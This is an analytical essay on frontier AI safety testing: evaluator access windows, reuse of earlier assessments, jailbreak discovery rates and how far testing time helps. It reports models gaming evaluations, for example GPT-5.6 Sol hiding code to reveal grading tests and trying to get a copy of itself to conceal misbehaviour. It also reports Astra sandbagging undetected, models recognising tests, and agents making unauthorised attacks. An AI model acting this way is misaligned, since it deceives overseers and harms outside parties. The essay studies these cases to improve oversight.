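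*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online essay, argued that launch partners had Claude Mythos Preview well before 7 April 2026, so Anthropic should have published its separate analysis earlier than it did. The rule at the time applied when Anthropic "released" a model, which might or might not include giving it to a few partners. The July version applies when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model, so a planner working under it can give partners access without triggering the analysis.

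A developer that reuses an earlier assessment also inherits any mistakes in it. In July 2026, Anthropic based its safety case for Claude Opus 5 partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had judged very low. It also tested Opus 5 directly and found no new alignment concerns. By 1 September, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Fable 5.1 as low instead of very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. If that uncertainty also applies to Fable 5, the comparison is weaker evidence that Opus 5 is safe. Developers that reuse results should record which models' assessments depend on them, so they know which to review when a result is revised.

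### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

Deciding what needs retesting is harder when a developer sells an already tested model in a more powerful form. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. The system card it published that day, *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), was only for Thinking.

Parv Mahajan and a co-author complained in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) that, as far as they could tell, OpenAI had run no safety evaluations on GPT-5.4 Pro. They thought it was probably the best model in the world for several tasks that matter to catastrophic risk, including biological research. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 83.3%, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. They noticed the missing system card after accidentally running a biology benchmark on the earlier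 GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version, which cost them $6,000 and produced surprisingly high scores. They considered it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mostly because OpenAI's existing classifiers also protected it. Their main objection was that researchers had no safety results for the strongest system on sale.

A reader replied that Pro was probably the same model as Thinking, with the same weights. Pro works through a problem several times in parallel, and software around it picks the best attempt. Customers could build something similar by sending Thinking the same question repeatedly. The reader argued that a proper safety test of Thinking should already allow for that, so a separate test of Pro would add little. OpenAI had argued similarly for GPT-5 in 2025, treating results from the ordinary model as strong proxies for the Pro setting and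 not rerunning its safety tests. The essay was corrected to accept that Pro was probably not a separate model and to admit that this should have been looked into more carefully. Its recommendations stayed the same.

Systems with identical weights can differ in capability because of the software around the model. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task 30% of the time. If the software lets it make ten independent attempts and always recognises a success, the system will solve the task 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). Real systems do worse, because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and the software sometimes picks a wrong answer, but the gain can still be large.

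The argument for reuse therefore holds only if OpenAI tested Thinking with close to the extra computing that Pro uses. OpenAI's framework requires tests to approximate the full capability an attacker could extract, using the highest-capability settings and the best available supporting software. If OpenAI did that, its results for Thinking also cover Pro, and a sentence in the system card could have explained this. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had said much the same about the earlier o3-pro, arguing that if the company skipped tests because it expected similar results, it should tell people.

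Mahajan's essay notes that OpenAI ran GPT-5's biological tests on the Pro setting because the ordinary model was already near a danger threshold and parallel computing could raise its scores. This suggests that a developer can reasonably reuse results when a model is far below a threshold, but should test the stronger setting when the model is close. Lack of time is a weak excuse for skipping the automated tests. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* reports that Epoch AI, a research group with access before release, had Pro's scores on a very hard mathematics benchmark ready to publish when the model came out.

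### What automation can speed up

In April 2025, after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance" (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Whether automation achieves that balance depends on the test.

Automation helps most when the work divides into many independent pieces. To test Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. If each task took half an hour, running them one at a time would take just over three years, but 1,000 copies of the model could finish in 27 hours. In the simulation, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also replays jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Half the prompts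 in each fixed jailbreak test came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise the attackers it met there.

Extra computers don't shorten a single long task, make laboratory cultures grow faster or help a novice learn a technique sooner. Experts still need time to decide whether a strange result indicates a danger or a fault in the test. OpenAI didn't correct the health scores from its misconfigured test until 19 days after Astra's launch. Automated tests also eventually stop being useful, and people have to design replacements. OpenAI retired two of its prompt-injection tests, which hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models scored too well on them.

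Running more tests helps little if the model can hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It did so mainly under instruction, so this isn't evidence that Astra hid anything in its ordinary tests. When a model might be hiding abilities, OpenAI's framework calls for either better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate of those abilities. Better elicitation could take weeks. A cautious estimate takes almost no time, but it may put the model over a threshold and require the developer to have stronger safeguards ready by launch day.

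## How long outside evaluators get, and with what access

Outside evaluators can't start until the developer gives them a checkpoint, and anything they find after launch comes too late to affect the release decision. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (writing as miclchen), lists the testing times that developers and evaluators published for models up to GPT-5.5. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked and corrected its output, and advises readers to check the original documents.

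The table below builds on that list. METR's own report confirms the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the rows for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from METR and OpenAI. Where the sources give no date of first access, the window runs from the start of testing. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Access or testing began | Window | Testing period | Version tested |
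|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting from Aug 2022 | Up to 7 months | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Feb 2024 | Outside groups | – | – | "A number of weeks" | February checkpoint |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | Early Mar | About 2.5 months | Ran on into June | Successive snapshots |
| o1-mini, 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 28 Aug | 15 days | 12 days | – |
| o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 3 Sep | 9 days | 6 days | – |
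| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | METR | – | – | About 1 week | – |
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | METR | – | – | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 Apr 2025 | METR | – | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | – |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | METR | 10 Jul | 28 days | 3 weeks | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | UK AISI | 22 Sep | 7 days | Under 1 week | Early snapshot |
| | Apollo Research | – | – | Under 1 week | – |
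| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 Nov 2025 | METR | 4 Nov | 15 days | 2 weeks | Early, then final |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 13 Nov | 11 days | 8 days | – |
| | US CAISI | – | – | 1 week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | – | – | 3 working days | – |
| | US CAISI | – | – | 1 week | – |
| | Apollo Research | 24 Jan | 12 days | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 2 Apr | 21 days | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
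| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 (broad release) | METR | – | – | – | Final, plus helpful-only |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | Apollo Research | – | – | 3 days | Near-final |
| | UK AISI | – | – | "Limited" | – |
| | SecureBio | – | – | – | Pre-release, plus helpful-only |

### What the table can show

The testing periods in the table were much longer in 2023 and early 2024 than they have been since, but the early testing was a different kind of work. OpenAI recruited individual experts to explore GPT-4 and GPT-4o while it was still changing the models. From o1-mini onwards, the evaluators are organisations with their own test methods, and their median testing period is seven days.

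Access times show no clear trend within this later group. METR's time rose from a week with GPT-4.5 to three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two shortest periods, UK AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 and Apollo's three days with Astra, were both in 2026 and could mark the start of a decline, although SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in between.

The rows don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI and METR give different lengths of time for the same work on o3 and o4-mini. Chen warns that an evaluator that receives a model seven days before launch may not have seven days to work on it, and Apollo indicated that its time with Opus 4.6 was shorter than the dates suggest. Some of the testing may have happened after launch, because the outside groups had a February checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for weeks and Google launched the model that same month.

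Developers also need time after testing to act on the results. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before release. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a week before launch, so the longer it tested, the less time Anthropic had to respond before launch. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice".

Missing entries limit the table more than these differences do. Chen listed only evaluations with a stated or approximate length. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to twelve evaluations done with developers, and the table gives testing periods for six of them. The table has no rows for the Claude Fable 5 series, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the entries since June 2026 cover only OpenAI. The gaps could bias the median in either direction. Developers may prefer to publish long testing periods, while evaluators have more reason to mention short ones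 because they help explain weak results.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gives an unusually detailed account of how testers can lose time:

- On 4 November 2025, METR received an early checkpoint. The next day it got a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of background questions.
- On 7 November, it received another checkpoint. OpenAI confirmed only on 11 November that this was the final one.
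- On 10 November, OpenAI answered the most important background questions.
- On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
- On 14 November, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review.

The published report uses results collected after the bug warning, except where it clearly refers to the early checkpoint. The preliminary report could therefore include only about two days of those results, although by then METR had spent ten days with some version of the model. The earlier work was still useful for setting up tests and for finding broken tasks by reading failed runs. But METR couldn't complete a fully fair comparison between its own agent software and OpenAI's, which was one of its checks on whether it had underestimated the model.

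Both "two weeks" and "two days" accurately describe this evaluation. The date to look for in a system card is when the evaluator first had a working copy of the release version.

### Reports that testers have less time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers had days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI's defence included Heidecke's remark about automation.

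Chen's list broadly supports the comparison. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, but METR had seven days with GPT-4.5. METR had longer with o3, which came out the same month as the newspaper's report. Automation is a better defence of OpenAI's internal tests than of the time it gave outsiders. Outside evaluators can also automate their work, but they need enough access to run automated tests, and eliciting an unfamiliar model's capabilities still takes time.

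In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared one connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap stopped them from running large evaluations before launch. Axios didn't name these testers or say how many there were. Apollo's three days with Astra a few weeks later fit the description, but METR got only six days with o1-preview as early as 2024. The complaint is credible for particular launches, but the table isn't enough to show that it holds across the industry.

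Money is another constraint. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. An evaluator has to pay for that work before the model arrives, however long the developer later allows for testing.

### What access lets evaluators do

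Usage limits can greatly reduce how much testing fits in an evaluator's window. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a task. If an evaluator runs 100 tasks once each and every attempt uses all 32 million, the total is 3.2 billion tokens. On a connection limited to 1 million tokens a minute, the tests take 53 hours. If four evaluators each run that many tests and share the connection equally, the tests take almost nine days, longer than the median testing period.

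The evaluator could save time by lowering the token budget. METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, and with that budget the shared test would take less than a day and a half. But METR learned this by testing with a larger budget, and the next model might make better use of the extra tokens.

Testers who have no helpful-only version can also miss much of what a model can do, because it refuses some of their questions. On one of OpenAI's own tests of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. SecureBio had a helpful-only version of Astra for testing capabilities and separate versions with safeguards for testing refusals.

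Evaluators testing safeguards need access to the configuration customers will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests, after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the launch configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak. UK AISI couldn't properly test that configuration, so it couldn't say whether the fix worked. An extra day with the final version might have been more useful than an extra week with the earlier one.

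Red-teamers work faster when they can see why an attack failed. The four private organisations that tested Astra's safeguards were told which stage had blocked a request. With ordinary customer access, they would have had to guess whether the model had refused or a classifier had stopped the answer.

Seeing a model's reasoning helps evaluators interpret its score. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but customers usually see only a summary or nothing. When a model fails a dangerous task, these steps can help show whether it was unable to do the task or failed on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, a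 small part of its testing. METR's monitor flagged seven for possible deliberate underperformance, but staff who read them judged them all to be false alarms.

This kind of evidence is weaker when a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, as Astra can to an unusual degree. Comparisons also depend on seeing the reasoning of older models. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning for two of its three days with the model but had never had this access for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the baseline for how often Astra recognised a test. UK AISI relied on reasoning summaries for some of its work, and up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

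Developers also hold background information that no amount of testing would give an outsider. METR's questions to OpenAI about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered matters such as:

- whether OpenAI had artificially suppressed relevant abilities;
- whether training had put direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning;
- whether OpenAI staff knew of tools or prompting methods that greatly improved its performance;
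- whether any internal evidence contradicted METR's main results.

A single answer could save days of work or show that a test needs repeating. But METR didn't independently verify the answers, and it assumed they were true when drawing its conclusions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. METR then called for greater access in investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

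Contact with the developer's staff also has practical value. METR had reason to repeat its November tests only because OpenAI told it about the bug. Some questions require working with the developer's staff and systems for longer than a launch usually allows. For example, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its internal AI agents.

Even with excellent access, an evaluator that has no right to publish its findings can only warn the developer. Customers and governments then have to trust the developer to pass the warning on.

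### METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week. METR had much deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol and could test the final checkpoint, a helpful-only version and a version that showed its raw reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up its agent software, updated answers to METR's background questions, other benchmark scores and information about internal incidents.

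GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't get a reliable measurement from its main test. METR therefore used the benchmark scores, together with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. An evaluator with only the model and a few days might have been unable to make that judgment.

The incident reports gave METR evidence about OpenAI as well as the model. In some incidents, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behaviour and that the company had shared it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. That inference is weaker if later models learn to avoid the monitors. METR thought that checking for this would require deep access to OpenAI's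 internal systems and would be impossible in a conventional pre-deployment evaluation.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its text. Both sides understood informally that this review was to check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information. Its access to non-public information made the evaluation unusually deep, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on that information. METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

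### Why evaluators can't insist on more time

A developer can usually refuse an inconvenient request from an evaluator and launch anyway, and it can choose a different evaluator next time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios, "You have to stay on their good side." Chan attributes short testing windows and limited access to evaluators' dependence on developers.

Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on developers for access. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. An evaluator that angers a developer could lose these, along with the chance to study the next model before its public release.

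An evaluator that gets too little time can publish a cautious result or decline to give a verdict. Apollo published a cautious result for Astra, concluding that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Its reasons included the short testing window and how often the model recognised that it was being tested. Apollo declined to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop, and Anthropic released the model ten days after giving Apollo its second checkpoint. Declining means the evaluator doesn't put its name to a weak test, but it leaves the public with less information and doesn't oblige the developer to wait.

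Evaluators have some influence because a developer gains credibility by naming them in its system card. METR's access to OpenAI's models improved a good deal between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no sign of a legal requirement. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation. Developers can therefore give good access voluntarily, but their goodwill is least dependable when a launch is late and a rival is close, which is also when evaluators are most likely to need more time.

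### What contracts and shared standards could change

A contract signed before the launch date is fixed would give an evaluator more power than a request made in the final week. Its most useful term would guarantee a testing period that begins when the evaluator receives a working copy of the release version, and restarts if the developer replaces that version or finds a serious bug. If METR's agreement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had guaranteed ten business days on these terms, the period would have restarted with the bug warning on 12 November, and OpenAI could not have launched until 26 November, a week later than it did.

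The contract could also reserve computing capacity for each evaluator, require a helpful-only version with visible reasoning, and set a deadline for answering background questions. To protect publication, it could limit the developer's review to confidential details. METR's assessment of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came close to this arrangement. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, METR left out nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no developer secrets and lets readers know whether the missing material matters.

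Each developer would still have to agree to such terms, and one that gave evaluators a month while its rivals gave them a week would bear the extra delay alone. A shared standard reduces this disadvantage. Chen quotes two documents from 2025 that both refer to 20 business days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least that long is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially novel systems.

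Of the evaluation windows since o1-mini with known dates, only METR's for GPT-5 was as long as the two documents recommend. METR received its first checkpoint exactly 20 business days before release, but it shared preliminary results on the 17th, so the main work took less than the recommended time.

Twenty business days is four weeks. In the worked schedule for a hypothetical launch, outside evaluators had two weeks, starting on day 3, and the developer could launch on day 23. With four weeks, the evaluators would finish on day 31. If the developer then took three days to complete the system card, it would launch on day 34, eleven days later than planned. Four weeks could be too long for a minor update that barely changes the model's capabilities, and too short for a test that needs new experiments. A standard that varied the period with the size of the change would suit both cases better,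 provided the developer alone didn't decide how large the change was.

Some evaluators want the launch date to matter less. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, no longer considers public release the important barrier, because a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company by then. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment risks than tests of one model at its public release. METR's first such assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and covered the companies' most capable internal models, and a second followed between August and October. Evaluators on this schedule don't have to finish before a particular product goes on sale. But a company can train and launch a new model between two assessments, and whoever tests that model's safeguards will still have the launch date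 as a deadline.

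## What more testing time finds, and what it cannot

More testing time helps most with flaws that testers can find, but not right away. As a simple model, suppose a flaw takes m tester-hours to find on average, and each hour of testing has the same chance of exposing it. The chance of finding it within H hours is then 1 − exp(−H/m).

The numbers here are illustrative. Let m be 10,000 hours. A team of 25 people working 40 hours a week puts in 2,000 hours over two weeks and has an 18% chance of finding the flaw. Over four weeks, the chance rises to 33%. If customers put in 100,000 hours of relevant use on the first day after launch, someone will almost surely find the flaw that day. At a steady rate of use, the first discovery would take 2.4 hours on average.

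| Average time to find the flaw | Found in 2,000 hours | Found in 4,000 hours | Found in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Almost surely | Almost surely | Almost surely |
| 3,000 hours | 49% | 74% | Almost surely |
| 10,000 hours | 18% | 33% | Almost surely |
| 1,000,000 hours | 0.2% | 0.4% | 10% |

Doubling the testing window raises the chance of finding any given flaw by at most 25 percentage points. If testers have a chance u of missing a flaw in the original window, they have a chance u² of missing it in a window twice as long, so the gain is u − u², which is never more than a quarter. The gain is largest for flaws that testers already had about an even chance of finding, and there is almost no gain for flaws that are very easy to find or very rare.

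Nobody knows m for a flaw that nobody has found, so the formula can't set a launch date. It also wrongly treats all hours as equal. If an hour of ordinary use is a hundredth as likely to find the flaw as an expert's hour, the 100,000 hours on launch day count as 1,000, and the chance of finding the flaw that day falls to 10%. Customers are good at finding faults that turn up in everyday work, but a jailbreak may need skills that few of them have. But attackers learn from each other, so once someone posts a working jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes.

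Fixing every flaw that testers report can also leave a model hardly any safer. Suppose a model has 50 different jailbreaks, each of which takes 500 hours to find on average. A tester will find one of them after about 10 hours. If the developer blocks only that one, finding the next will take about 10 hours and 12 minutes (500/49 hours). A broader fix might block many of the jailbreaks at once, but the developer can only find out by testing again.

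### How long safeguards hold

The best data for checking the model come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which records how long its experts need to break a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known attack worked, but more than 7 hours for the second, which required a new attack.

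Two systems are too few to show a trend, and AISI found large differences even among recent models. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on its results, gave jailbreak times for one model that varied about thirtyfold with the kind of request. Later, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, according to a summary of OpenAI's account by Penligent, a security company.

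| System | Kind of request | Expert time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading system six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Latest models from different developers | Not specified | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
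| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Within hours in some rounds |

If a single expert takes an average of 7 hours to find a jailbreak, they would find one in a 40-hour week more than 99% of the time. That fits AISI's record of finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of the report. A week is therefore usually long enough for skilled testers to show that the safeguards can fail. The reason to give them longer is to let the developer make repairs and the testers attack again. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks on GPT-5.6 that AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. This looks more like the example with 50 linked jailbreaks than a search for a single flaw.

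The length of the testing window will matter more if safeguards keep improving. Another fortyfold gain would raise the average from 7 hours to 280. One expert would then succeed within a week only 13% of the time, and within four weeks 44% of the time. But expert hours are a poorer measure of how much testing took place than they used to be. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes AISI's red team using an algorithm to send one system thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. Comparing two red-teaming rounds therefore requires the number of attempts and the computing power used, as well as the hours.

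A more capable model doesn't automatically have stronger safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no correlation between the two (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). It attributes the differences in safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them. Scheduling time for that work may therefore do more good than lengthening the test that follows it.

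### Problems that turn up late

Extra time also allows better elicitation in capability tests. AISI spent two weeks refining the instructions and tools it gave to one model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup needed only about 13% as many tokens to match the old setup's performance at one level. For testers who share a capped connection, that would be equivalent to nearly eight times the capacity. An evaluator with three working days could not have done this work from scratch, but it could bring a setup refined on an earlier model.

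Developers and customers continue this work after launch. In late 2024, the best outside software for running models as agents raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over a basic setup. The gap narrowed in AISI's later results. A pre-launch capability score is still closer to a minimum than a maximum of what the model can do, because customers may have months to improve on the testers' setup.

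Some problems become known only once a model is in use. Three weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol's broad release, an eWeek article (2026) on METR's test of the model mentioned developers' reports that it had deleted files and production data. In some cases the developers had given it extensive permissions, and the reports didn't establish a single underlying defect. They are consistent with the prediction that many hours of ordinary use will expose faults that a small team misses, but they don't show that another two weeks of testing would have caught these problems.

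New tests also find new problems. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI published an evaluation in which Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. Extra testing days before launch would have exposed this behaviour only if AISI had already built the test or could have built it in that time.

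### When scoring decides the result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a test can run to the end and still not give a usable answer. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A 10-hour horizon means that the model has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 10 hours, not that it can run for 10 hours.

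Sol often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task had ruled out. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
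|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it doesn't solve the problem. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

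More runs might have narrowed the uncertainty around each figure, but METR would still have had to choose between them. The right choice depends partly on the danger being assessed. A stolen answer should not count as a success when testing whether the model can do research, but an unexpected way into a protected file might reasonably count as one when testing its hacking ability. METR could try to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, although a model this good at finding loopholes might find others. METR also suspects that its prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so two careful teams could get different cheating rates from the same model.

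The problem extends beyond Sol. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking capability. Evaluators therefore have to allow time to read transcripts as well as run tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment, or hide what it can do. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and Apollo cited test recognition as one reason for its cautious result on Astra. Clues that reveal a test are hard to remove. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, an AI agent in a closed test environment worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures, and inferred the identity of one human operator.

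In the discovery model, a model's ability to recognize tests raises m, the average time needed to find a flaw. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect the test, and it detects nine tests out of ten. A flaw that would have taken 10,000 hours to find on average now takes 100,000, and the two-week team's chance of finding it drops from 18% to 2%. More time still helps a little, but less than making the test more realistic would. If the model always detects the test, m is infinite and testing of that kind will never find the flaw.

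Models might also hide abilities from evaluators. By late 2025, AISI had shown that models could deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks when told to, but had not seen one do so unprompted during testing. Its detection methods became less accurate when a larger model worked on a more complex task with tools, possibly because hard tasks produce many unintentional mistakes, which monitors struggle to tell from deliberate ones. Extra days would give evaluators more failures to examine but would not make any of them easier to interpret.

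A model can also behave well in an alignment test simply because it was trained to do well on such tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, argues that outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. More testing time doesn't provide those methods, though it might let an evaluator look at a wider range of evidence.

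### Tests that have become too easy

METR's time-horizon test has also become too easy for the strongest models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for Opus 4.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long people would take on them instead of measuring it. METR had already acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the latest models could do most of the tasks in its suite.

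The online essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the test can't distinguish even plainly different models. The confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and is, according to the essay, obviously better. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when both models attempt the same tasks. The complaint still matters for launch decisions, because a developer usually needs to compare a model with one released two or three months earlier.

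Running the same test suite for longer helps little. If only five tasks are hard enough, a hundred attempts at each will give precise success rates on those five, but the evaluator will still have to guess how the model would do on others. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power changes a model's measured capability and even how fast the field appears to advance. Two scores are therefore hard to compare unless the testers used similar limits.

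METR has since built harder tests, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of these tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, so for now evaluators can't count on models to produce the next generation of tests. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

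Harder tests are also expensive. A hacking test built on 20 unpublished software flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million for the flaws alone, at the prices quoted by Chris Canal of EquiStamp. Canal also told Axios that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save the money but mean testing the model on other people's systems.

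### The argument for testing before release

Some evaluators object to making public release the deadline for safety testing. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, January 2025) argues that testing just before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model, however, can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue its own aims during training or internal use. Testing done just before release can come too late to prevent these harms.

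METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can take a model off sale or stop its staff using it, but as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them. METR therefore recommended that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it, test for dangerous ones before wide internal use, and tell the public more about unreleased models. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) similarly argues that regulation should include safeguards for risky non-public uses as well as public releases.

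Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn makes the same objection, and the Hugging Face break-in during OpenAI's testing in July 2026 is an example of the harm he means. AISI has since disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine hacking evaluations. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. These cases are strong evidence that testing can itself be dangerous. If the test environment isn't secure, longer testing also gives more time for something to go wrong.

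### Assessing the whole company

METR's alternative is to assess whole companies at regular intervals. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI. In the first assessment, in early 2026, METR asked what the internal AI agents at four companies could do, whether they might attempt something harmful, and whether the companies would stop them.

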